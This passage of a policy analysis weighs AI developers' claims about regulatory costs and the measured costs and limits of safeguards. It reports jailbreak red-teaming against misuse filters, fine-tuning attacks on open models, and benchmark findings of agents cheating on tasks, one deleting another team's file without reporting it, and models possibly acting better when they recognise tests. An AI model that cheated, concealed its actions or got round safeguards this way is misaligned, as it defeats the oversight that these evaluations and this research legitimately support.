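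OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. It has since signed licensing deals with publishers, including the Financial Times and News Corp. The deals don't disprove the claim, though critics sometimes say they do, because licensed articles are still under copyright. They show that OpenAI can pay for some of its material, but not whether it could afford to license everything it needs or whether a model trained only on out-of-copyright work would be any good. A legislator considering a licensing requirement needs to know how much licensing would cost, which OpenAI's claim did not address.

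OpenAI (2024) raised a different kind of objection to California's S.B. 1047. It wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. It also quoted a member of Congress who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. The letter contained no cost estimate and no claim that any safeguard was impossible.

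Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which it considered a federal matter. But its main argument was about who should regulate. OpenAI also told Wiener that its voluntary commitments to the White House had reinforced its existing practices. Wiener could not tell from the letter how much the bill would have added to those practices.

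Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody will ever know whether engineers would have left.

### California's narrower laws

S.B. 53, which California passed the following year, is not a fair test of OpenAI's warning about the vetoed bill. Using it as one would repeat the mistake in the cotton-dust comparison, where critics compared a forecast for a strict draft with the cost of a weaker rule. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the vetoed bill required annual independent audits and allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. S.B. 53 dropped the audits and capped penalties at $1 million per violation. For a model that cost $500 million in computing, the largest penalty for a first violation fell from $50 million to $1 million.

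Legislators also removed safety and liability provisions from S.B. 53 after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

The law has not caused any obvious slowdown. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), two of whose contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, describes "striking advances" in mathematics and coding in the year after the law passed. This counts against a prediction that any state regulation would stall the industry, but such a broad description would not reveal a delay of a few weeks in each model's release. California is still deciding important details, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be.

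There is also no useful figure for what S.B. 53 costs. The developers' filings to investors mention the burden of such laws but give no cost estimate, and supporters of disclosure have no better data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes further reports on models that companies use in-house. Its forecast that each report would be fairly cheap for a developer that already publishes safety information about its models is as untested as the industry's, and its analysis leaves out the time, staff and resources involved.

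A law can also cost little because it does little. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that S.B. 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. Harrington and colleagues said of older rules that society pays less and gets less, and that may be true here too.

California's A.B. 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI objected that this would give others a "roadmap" to how it develops and trains its models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published statements, though some were brief and vague. Google used a single short statement for generative AI services ranging from advertising to YouTube.

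Competitors can learn almost nothing from statements like Google's, so if such statements satisfy the law, xAI's fear was exaggerated. If the law requires more detail, these companies have not fully complied and xAI's objection is untested. A court or regulator would have to decide how much detail the law requires to settle which is true.

### When companies moved quickly

Companies have sometimes made changes at short notice that they might have been expected to call impractical. In January 2026 xAI restricted image generation in its chatbot Grok after users made sexualised pictures of real people with it. However, switching off or restricting a feature is much easier than building a filter that blocks every abusive picture and allows the rest.

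European law now requires something closer to the filter. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent. According to Cooley, the ban also covers systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards to reliably prevent them. How well image generators meet that standard, and how many legitimate requests they refuse to do so, will be better evidence than the emergency restrictions.

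Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR, an organisation that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. CSIS reports that five developers, including xAI and Microsoft, have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for government testing before release. A large developer could therefore hardly claim that outside testing is impossible in principle. It could still object to the terms of a testing rule, since a company that volunteers can negotiate what the testers see and how long they take.

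The most revealing case is the requirement for outside audits, which legislators removed from the California and New York bills. In December 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. If they do, it will be hard to argue that a state law could not have required this with a year's notice.

So far the companies have only agreed to audits. A company can sign a contract with an auditor in a few weeks and still give the auditor little access or too little time. The commitment is also voluntary, whereas an audit required by law could expose a company to penalties. To learn whether audits are practical, a legislator would need to see what the auditors examined, what the companies refused to show them, and whether the work delayed any releases.

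### Complaints with something behind them

Critics were most clearly right about a deadline. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that the AI Act's timetable was unrealistic for most organisations. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to show that they met the high-risk requirements, and the European standards bodies were planning about 35 of them. The article estimated that most would not be ready until the end of 2025 or early 2026, and that a company would need six to 12 months to put just one into practice. It called for at least 12 more months.

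The standards were late, and the EU gave companies 16 more months for stand-alone systems. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it said that missing standards and guidance, and delays in appointing national authorities, risked significantly raising compliance costs. Officials and standards bodies can therefore make a rule more expensive than forecast, even if companies do everything they should. Companies depended on outsiders to finish work they needed, as refiners did with cellulosic fuel.

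Small companies also have a strong case in Europe. The Commission acknowledged in 2021 that a small firm with a high-risk product would bear costs similar to a large one's. At CEPS's highest estimate, a new quality management system would cost a company with sales of €2 million 16.5 per cent of a year's revenue, and a company with sales of €2 billion less than 0.02 per cent.

Bonefeld-Dahl's estimate is higher. She says that a company with 50 workers that builds AI into machinery or medical devices would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The lower figure comes from the Commission's 2021 background study and the higher one partly from a German AI industry association, so neither is a record of what companies spent. She had also asked the EU to move several kinds of product out of the Act's stricter regime, and in July 2026 it did so for machinery.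 Part of her forecast therefore covers duties that machine makers will never face.

She also describes a loss that would not show up in any accounts. Animals kept setting off the safety barriers at a factory and stopping production at night, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people. It abandoned the project after looking at the paperwork the AI Act would require. The loss may be real, and O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) point out in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that lost opportunities are harder to observe than compliance costs and may become larger over time. But the company is anonymous, and a camera that decides whether to stop a machine for a person ought to meet a high standard. Some of the paperwork, such as the data protection assessment, also comes from older privacy law.

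The frontier laws in California and New York burden start-ups much less, because they apply only to developers of very large models. A small firm that complains about these laws should first explain why they would apply to it.

OpenAI's warning about a patchwork of state laws has partly come true. Koonin counts about 370 AI-related measures introduced in state legislatures in 2026. Most have nothing to do with frontier models, and developers only have to keep track of the bills that never pass. But three states now have frontier laws with different terms. A developer can satisfy two reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one, but there is no equivalent solution when states define an incident differently. No one, including OpenAI, has published an estimate of what these differences cost.

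The fear of losing ground to foreign rivals is the hardest to check. Koonin expects authoritarian societies to treat limits on AI development as optional while open societies comply. Bonefeld-Dahl notes that Europe accounts for only 7.5 per cent of global AI investment. But the AI Act's most expensive duties have not yet taken effect, so they can explain that figure only if investors stayed away in anticipation. Testing this would require comparing AI investment in Europe, before and after the Act was proposed in 2021, with investment in similar technologies that the Act does not cover.

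### Companies that ask for rules

Some developers have asked for regulation. Eight days before his remarks in London, Altman urged Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 and published its own proposal for a transparency law. In September, Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted safety rules based on fast-changing industry practices, with government oversight.

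Critics suspect that large developers want rules because smaller rivals would find them harder to afford. That suspicion is reasonable for a licence that every developer must obtain, or for the EU's high-risk duties. It is less reasonable for Anthropic's proposal, which would apply only to the largest developers, so start-ups would have no compliance costs until they grew large enough to be covered.

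Anthropic could still gain over its large competitors from a law that copied its existing practices. Every other framework in CSIS's comparison included protection of model weights, and CSIS found it surprising that Anthropic's proposal did not. Anthropic has also said it may be unable to provide the highest level of this protection on its own. The omission may have an innocent explanation, but legislators should look at what a company's preferred law leaves out as well as what it requires.

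Such laws also have support from outside the companies that might benefit. The think tank AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

### What an ex post study would need

The table sorts the main claims by kind and shows how far anyone can judge them.

| Claim | Kind | What happened to the rule | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
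| Mueller: AI Act will cost €31bn | Cost | EU postponed the main duties | Method wrong, real cost unknown |
| Altman: OpenAI may have to leave the EU | Impossible | Lawmakers changed the draft | Threat withdrawn, feasibility untested |
| OpenAI: models need copyrighted work | Impossible | No ban on using it | Untested |
| OpenAI: S.B. 1047 will drive away talent | Competition | Governor vetoed it | Untestable |
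| xAI: data summaries will help rivals | Competition | In force | Unclear, as some summaries are vague |
| *Making digital regulation work*: deadline too early | Deadline | EU extended it | Correct |
| Bonefeld-Dahl: €320,000 or more for a small firm | Cost | EU eased and postponed it | Too early |

Seven claims, chosen because they were prominent, cannot show how often AI companies exaggerate. In most of these cases the rule changed, stalled or never existed, so there is no outcome to compare the claim with. As with older rules, warnings are hardest to check when they succeed in changing or stopping the rule.

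A better record would start with the exact bill text each company objected to. Researchers would then need to know how many developers the final law covered, what each did before it passed, and how much staff time and money each later spent on tests, reports, audits and legal advice. They would also need the planned and actual release dates of models, the reasons for any delay, and a list of products that companies withheld from one state or country but sold elsewhere.

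A rise in a developer's safety spending after a new law would be a misleading measure of the law's cost on its own, because spending can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on safety the year before a law and $60 million the year after. If a similar developer outside the law's reach goes from $40 million to $52 million, most of the first developer's increase probably had other causes, and the best estimate of the law's cost is $8 million. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one unusual company could change that estimate completely. Illinois offers a useful comparison because its law requires outside audits and California's does not, but many of the same companies operate in both states.

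Researchers would also have to keep forecasts separate from outcomes. O'Keefe and Frazier list $55 billion for California's consumer privacy law among their examples of what regulation costs, but that figure is a forecast from a state assessment published in 2019, before the law took effect.

AI may soon make these comparisons harder. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future systems to run safety tests, compile reports and notify regulators of incidents cheaply, and they suggest that some laws should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. If they are right, a reporting duty that would have occupied a large team in 2024 might take a few hours in 2028. As with CFCs, a delay could then make a forecast that was accurate when made look greatly exaggerated.

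## What do AI safeguards cost when measured, and which do not yet work?

Nobody yet knows what the new AI laws cost, but researchers have measured the cost of several safeguards that such laws might require. Most of the figures come from developers, who usually report the extra computing power a safeguard needs as a share of what the model already uses. That share has mostly been small, and in one case it fell by more than 90% in a year. Other safeguards don't work yet, so nobody can give a meaningful figure for their cost.

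### Filters that watch for misuse

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the training. Anthropic therefore added separate AI models that check the user's request and the main model's answer, and stop the answer if it looks like help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that these filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing power used and refused an extra 38 of every 10,000 requests from ordinary users.

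A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version that needs much less compute. It uses a probe, a very small classifier that works from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model produces these anyway, so checking them takes almost no extra compute. The probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent to a larger, more accurate filter.

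The table compares this version with three earlier designs, all of which Anthropic paid people to attack. An attack counts as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Cost, with the first design as 100 | Serious breaches | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
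| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if suspicious | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger filter if suspicious | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the old filters' cost, not of the model's. If the old filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing bill, the new system adds about 0.8 per cent, which fits the roughly 1 per cent reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. For every $1 billion a developer spends on running its models, filtering would cost about $10 million instead of $237 million.

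The percentage also depends on which model the filter protects. Anthropic calculated the 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4, although it tried the system on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper to run. A filter that costs one cent per conversation adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 conversation, but 5 per cent to the cost of a 20-cent one. A developer of small, cheap models could therefore truthfully report a higher overhead than Anthropic's for the same filter.

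In January 2025, a developer could accurately have told legislators that, with the technology of the day, such filters would add nearly a quarter to its computing bill. As a forecast for 2026, that figure would have been more than 20 times too high. Part of the saving came from general progress in AI. When Anthropic's researchers built the third design, they cut the larger filter's cost to a third by basing it on a newer model and running it more efficiently.

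Google has also found that probes cost little to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They note that having a second, equally capable model check every request could double the cost of answering it. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini itself at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Gemini only when the probe was unsure produced fewer errors than using it every time, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google now uses such probes in its public products.

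Those figures exclude the cost of developing a probe. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that training on long prompts would cost more than ten times as much. They designed new kinds of probe partly to avoid that expense. A large developer can spread such costs over far more users than a small one.

Smaller companies can nevertheless build probes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the start-up Reflection AI made for its Beam model. The probe reduced the model's output by only 0.6 per cent when 64 people used the model at once, but that figure excludes the extra graphics processor the probe ran on. One more processor would add 12.5 per cent to the hardware if the model needed eight, but less than 2 per cent if it needed 64.

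Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 per cent for a monitor based on another company's language model. The researchers had set the detectors to flag at most 5 per cent of a collection of harmless but difficult sessions. Anthropic's newest filter refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests, though this rate is not directly comparable with the 5 per cent limit, because difficult cases set off more false alarms than ordinary ones. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a filter would interrupt 5,000 of them at a rate of 0.05 per cent and 500,000 at 5 per cent. The developer's computing bill would not reflect the effect of these interruptions on users. A filter for cyber misuse would affect security professionals most, because their legitimate requests closely resemble an attacker's.

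### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to dangerous biology from the training data of several models. The researchers came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models; and the University of Oxford. A keyword search cleared more than nine-tenths of the documents, and a small classifier examined the rest.

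The classifier used an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing power needed to train a model. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 processors. Renting them at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost less than $9,000.

The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the researchers did not try to make them competitive with the best models of that size. The percentage would probably be lower for a larger model, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters. With the same text and filter, a model with ten times as many parameters would need about ten times as much computing to train, so the filter's share would fall to about 0.08 per cent.

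Lost knowledge may be a bigger drawback than the computing required. In one version the researchers discarded everything the keyword search had flagged, which removed more than 8 per cent of the documents. They found no loss of unrelated abilities, but a model that knows less about viruses is less useful to people who develop vaccines. A developer with customers in medicine could legitimately object to this, and could support the objection by measuring how much worse a filtered model did on those customers' work.

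### Testing and proof

The available figures on pre-release testing mostly cover working hours and prizes, so they understate the full cost. For the 2025 study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time would be worth about $472,000 and $174,000, respectively. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the security start-up Gray Swan, reports more than $1 million in prizes for contests that produced 8.5 million conversations, or about 12 cents a conversation, excluding staff and computing.

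A frontier developer could easily afford such sums, so delay is the more serious objection. Fifty testers could put in 1,736 hours in one 35-hour week, but hiring more testers may not shorten the time one person needs to work out a difficult attack. The only attack that got Anthropic's second design to answer all eight questions took 100 hours to develop, so a test that gave each person one working week would probably have missed it.

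Until recently, most companies would have been right to call machine-checked proof an impractical safeguard. Engineers can prove that a program has some property, such as never crashing because of a memory error, but this used to take experts years. The proofs for seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make such proofs much cheaper. He pointed out that an AI model's mistakes do little harm in this work, because a separate program rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

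Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Comparing this work with seL4's 20 person-years would not give a valid estimate of the saving, because the seL4 team proved that the system does everything its specification requires, whereas Claude proved narrower properties. For example, it proved that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Even so, a company that rejected machine-checked proofs as too slow in 2024 would need to reconsider.

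### When one developer manages what another does not

Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI have each built a cheap misuse detector for a different model, so another developer could not easily claim that such detectors are unaffordable. Comparisons between developers are harder to interpret when results differ widely and nobody knows how much the developers with better results spent.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, sometimes cheat by finding a shortcut that fools whoever scores the task or by doing something the user would not allow. Gray Swan tested models for this in 25 scenarios and published the results in December 2026. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal,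 2026) gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Those results would make it hard for xAI to argue that nobody can build an agent that rarely cheats on these tasks. Google could not argue this either, because its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 per cent of runs. But the gap has at least three possible explanations: avoiding cheating may be expensive, some developers may care less about it, or the test may suit some models better than others.

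There is little evidence that developers must make models less capable to reduce cheating. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and that its researchers blamed training methods. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least and is one of the most capable models. Better training could still be expensive, and Gray Swan does not record what developers spent on it.

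Some improvement is almost free. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed what the models must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often when told not to. Such instructions are therefore not a reliable safeguard, but they cost so little that a developer could hardly cite cost as a reason for not trying them.

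An older comparison also suggests that developers' priorities matter. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected models' scores on a Stanford safety benchmark, where 1 is the best score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.93, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.40, the lowest of the eight models. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.79, above the 0.74 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a developer's wealth does not explain the ranking. xAI did badly on two quite different tests about a year apart, so the choice of test is probably not the whole explanation. However, a model can raise its score on some safety tests by refusing too much, and these scores do not measure how often each model refused harmless requests.

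Results still depend heavily on the choice of test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In its cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. OpenAI did worse than Anthropic in those tests, the reverse of Gray Swan's result, although AISI tested older models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites another test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. Google's newest models did worse on cheating than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best, but were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

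Small differences in Gray Swan's ranking may also be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent. A regulator could use that difference to reject the claim that frequent cheating on such tasks is unavoidable, but would have to ask the developers what preventing it costs.

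### Where claims of infeasibility have support

Developers have good reason to say that no misuse filter will stop every determined expert. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Its paid testers found no attack on the third design that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most dangerous questions in a field. Those experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible.

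A low success rate per attempt can also make a model look safer than it is. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4 per cent. If each attempt independently had that chance, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice attempts are not independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying. A single success may also yield only part of what an attacker needs. Even so, 1,179 of the 4,508 people who took part in Gray Swan's public testing broke at least one model.

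Whether a filtering requirement is feasible therefore depends on how the rule defines success. No developer has built a filter that blocks every attack, so a law requiring one would demand more than anyone has achieved. A law could instead require that a model withstand a set amount of expert testing without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's newest system met a standard of this kind over 1,736 hours of testing, but experts broke the earlier design, which suggests that results depend heavily on who does the testing.

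Openly released models are harder to protect because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor the copies other people run, or recall them if it discovers a danger. Any lasting protection has to be part of the model itself, which people can modify. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo earlier protections of this kind. Their own filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biological text.

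That large improvement weakens the claim that nothing can be done. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied from elsewhere, and that none of the defences they tested withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering may also suit biology better than cybersecurity. Removing texts about dangerous viruses leaves most of a model's abilities intact, whereas removing everything useful to a hacker would probably make it a worse programmer.

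A developer that says it cannot protect an open model against determined misuse is therefore probably right at present. It could still keep the weights private and put filters around the model, as Anthropic and Google do. It would then lose the advantages of openness, including outside research and wider access, so the dispute is partly about whether those advantages justify the risk.

The third well-supported claim, made by Anthropic, is that a company cannot protect its model weights from the most capable states without outside help. The RAND report Anthropic cited sets out five levels of weight security, from protection against amateurs to protection against a top-priority operation by a leading state, and describes only the highest as out of reach.

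Alfano and colleagues say that in October 2026 AI models uncovered critical flaws in widely used software, and that cyberattacks increased. Machine-checked proofs could eliminate some of those flaws from the software that guards a model's weights, but the proofs would not stop an employee from stealing the weights or a spy from tampering with hardware before it reaches the data centre.

It would also be hard to test whether a company had solved the problem. A regulator can hire people to attack a misuse filter, but it cannot easily hire the equivalent of a foreign intelligence service. Even if a rival has never detected a theft, that does not disprove the claim, since a skilled thief might leave no trace. National security agencies are better placed than competitors to judge a developer's defences.

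### The incentive to say that safeguards work

Developers also have reason to exaggerate how well their safeguards work. Customers and investors want to hear that a product is safe, and policies like Anthropic's require a developer to have adequate safeguards before it can release a more capable model. A company might therefore overstate both the cost of a safeguard that legislators want to require and the effectiveness of one it already has. Low overhead isn't evidence that a safeguard works, because a filter that blocked nothing could cost almost nothing to run and would never refuse a legitimate request.

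The most widely quoted results from Anthropic's 2025 study came from two different systems. The testers who spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak were attacking a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions did. The overhead of 23.7 per cent and the small rise in refusals came from a later system, which Sharma and colleagues tested mainly with automated attacks. They explain this in the paper, but someone who read only the summary might think one system had achieved both results. Later tests of filters of the same general design found 13 serious breaches. In four of them, the attackers got answers to all eight target questions, after an average of 27 hours' work.

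The choice of comparison can also make an improvement look larger. Anthropic announced that its newest system refused 87 per cent fewer harmless requests than the original, comparing the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. When the researchers compared the four designs, the oldest refused only 0.073 per cent, so the improvement was about 32 per cent. The newest also refused more harmless requests than the two intermediate designs.

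The evidence that the newest system is also harder to break is fairly weak. Testers found one serious breach in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest design. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time. At the third design's rate, they would produce one or none almost half the time. These estimates unrealistically treat every attempt as independent and equally skilled, and the testers were not attacking the same underlying model each time. The newest system may well be the strongest, but one breach is too few to show that it is stronger than the design before it.

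Reflection AI reports that its probe reduced the success rate of a set of attacks from 8.27 per cent to 0.56 per cent. The researchers replayed attacks that people had already made on Beam, so attackers who knew about the probe and could adapt to it would probably succeed more often than this.

OpenAI published a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September and revised its section on alignment on 9 September. The revision said more about the limits of the company's tests, including that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also told readers to take account of the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and findings on whether the model could tell that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*,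 a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that several of the report's safety claims remain unjustified, and that some of the model's apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign.

Outside testers reduce this problem but can have interests of their own. Gray Swan publishes its rankings and also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. AISI has no evaluations business to protect. It found that every model it tested for cheating had tried to cheat, a result no developer had a commercial reason to publish.

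## How much should a developer's claim be discounted at a given threshold?

The right discount varies from claim to claim. A rule-setter can get an estimate from someone other than the developer, correct the developer's figure for the errors found in similar past figures, and combine the two, giving more weight to the more reliable one. Invented numbers can illustrate this method, but a real rule would need numbers of its own.

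### Correcting a cost claim

Suppose a law would require a new misuse filter for models above some capability threshold. A developer says the filter would cost $100 million a year, while an engineer working for the regulator estimates $20 million. Past claims like the developer's have typically been 2.5 times too high.

The calculation works best on a logarithmic scale, where a claim of double the real cost and a claim of half the real cost are equally far off in opposite directions. This avoids the distortion in average ratios. Logarithms also deal with the skew in costs. Simpson points out that multiplying several uncertain quantities tends to produce a lognormal distribution, which is lopsided in dollars but a symmetrical bell curve in logarithms.

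Both figures need a margin of error. Say the engineer's estimate has a log standard deviation of 0.8, which means there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the real cost lies between $9 million and $45 million. The developer's claim, once corrected, has a slightly larger one of 0.9. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Correct the claim. $100 million divided by 2.5 is $40 million.
2. Weight each figure by one over the square of its log standard deviation. The engineer's estimate gets 1/0.8², or 1.56, and the corrected claim gets 1/0.9², or 1.23. As shares of the total, that is 56 per cent and 44 per cent.
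3. Average the logarithms with those weights. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00 and that of 40 is 3.69, so the average is 3.30. Converting back gives a combined median of about $27 million.
4. Find the new margin of error. The combined log standard deviation is 1/√2.80, or 0.60. A 90 per cent range extends 1.645 times that far each way, which is a factor of about 2.7. The range is therefore about $10 million to $73 million.

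The best guess is that the real cost is about a quarter of what the developer claimed, but it could plausibly be almost three-quarters. The table shows how the estimate changes if the 2.5 is wrong.

| Typical overstatement ratio | Corrected claim | Combined median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no exaggeration) | $100m | $41m | $15m–$109m |
| 1.5 | $67m | $34m | $13m–$91m |
| 2.5 | $40m | $27m | $10m–$73m |
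| 4 | $25m | $22m | $8m–$59m |
| 10 | $10m | $15m | $6m–$39m |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 10 reduces the answer by a factor of less than three, because the answer also depends on the engineer's estimate. Without that estimate, the answer would fall by a factor of ten. A regulator with a limited budget would therefore do better to pay for a good estimate of its own than to argue about the exact ratio.

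A rule-setter who suspects that the true ratio could easily be 1.5 or 4 can widen the claim's margin of error. Adding an extra log standard deviation of 0.5 changes the result little, giving a combined median of $26 million and a range of $9 million to $73 million.

It matters more if the engineer relied on the developer's figures, as agencies often do. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the median is still about $26 million, but the range widens to between $8 million and $87 million.

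Anyone comparing costs with benefits should also use the average cost instead of the median. In the original example, a few very expensive outcomes pull the average up to about $32 million.

### Weighing a claim of infeasibility

When a developer says that a safeguard cannot be built, the rule-setter needs a probability that the claim is true, because there is no number to divide by 2.5. Bayes' rule shows how much the objection should change that probability.

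Suppose 20 of 100 proposed requirements are infeasible. A developer objects to 95 per cent of the infeasible ones, which is 19, and to 60 per cent of the feasible ones, which is 48. Of its 67 objections, 19 are right, so an objection raises the probability that a requirement is infeasible from 20 per cent to about 28 per cent.

The rule-setter would have learned more if the developer had not objected. The developer accepts 33 of the requirements, and only one of those is infeasible, so a requirement that draws no objection has a 3 per cent chance of being infeasible.

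How much an objection means depends on how freely the developer makes them.

| Developer's habit | Objects if infeasible | Objects if feasible | Probability of infeasibility after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Usually objects | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| Objects selectively | 95% | 10% | 70% |

If a developer always objects, its objection provides no information, so the probability stays at 20 per cent rather than falling to zero. Coleman (2015) similarly argues in *Do Corporations Cry Wolf?* that false alarms are dangerous because they teach people to ignore real threats, and that some rules really are unworkable.

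Better evidence can move the probability much further. Suppose the regulator looks for records showing that a rival developer spent heavily on the same safeguard and failed. Suppose also that it would find such records 70 per cent of the time if the safeguard is infeasible and 10 per cent of the time if it is feasible. The first figure is below 100 per cent because some rivals will not have tried. Of the 20 infeasible requirements, 14 would have such records, and so would eight of the 80 feasible ones. Finding them therefore raises the probability that the safeguard is infeasible from 20 per cent to 14 out of 22, or about 64 per cent.

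That figure does not account for the developer's objection, which brings the probability to 28 per cent. From there, finding the same records raises it to about 73 per cent, and finding none lowers it to about 12 per cent. Both results assume that the rival failed independently. If the two companies copied the same unsuccessful method, the second failure adds little evidence.

Some evidence points the other way. Coleman notes that Lee Iacocca, who gave the warning about the Clean Air Act, also signed Ford's much more cheerful annual report. The report told shareholders that the industry had grown even in countries where government policies made owning a car several times more expensive. A company is much more likely to write that if it does not expect to close.

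### Which past cases are similar enough?

The 2.5 and the 60 per cent have to come from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to predict its outcome. Simpson warns that pooling different kinds of rules requires "truly heroic assumptions". An underestimate for power stations does not offset an overestimate for cars. A narrow class avoids this problem but may contain only two or three cases.

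Which past claims make a fair comparison depends first on what the developer is claiming. A record of exaggerated costs is weak evidence that claims about competition or deadlines are exaggerated too. To judge a claim about a deadline, a rule-setter would need to compare how long companies said they needed in the past with how long they took.

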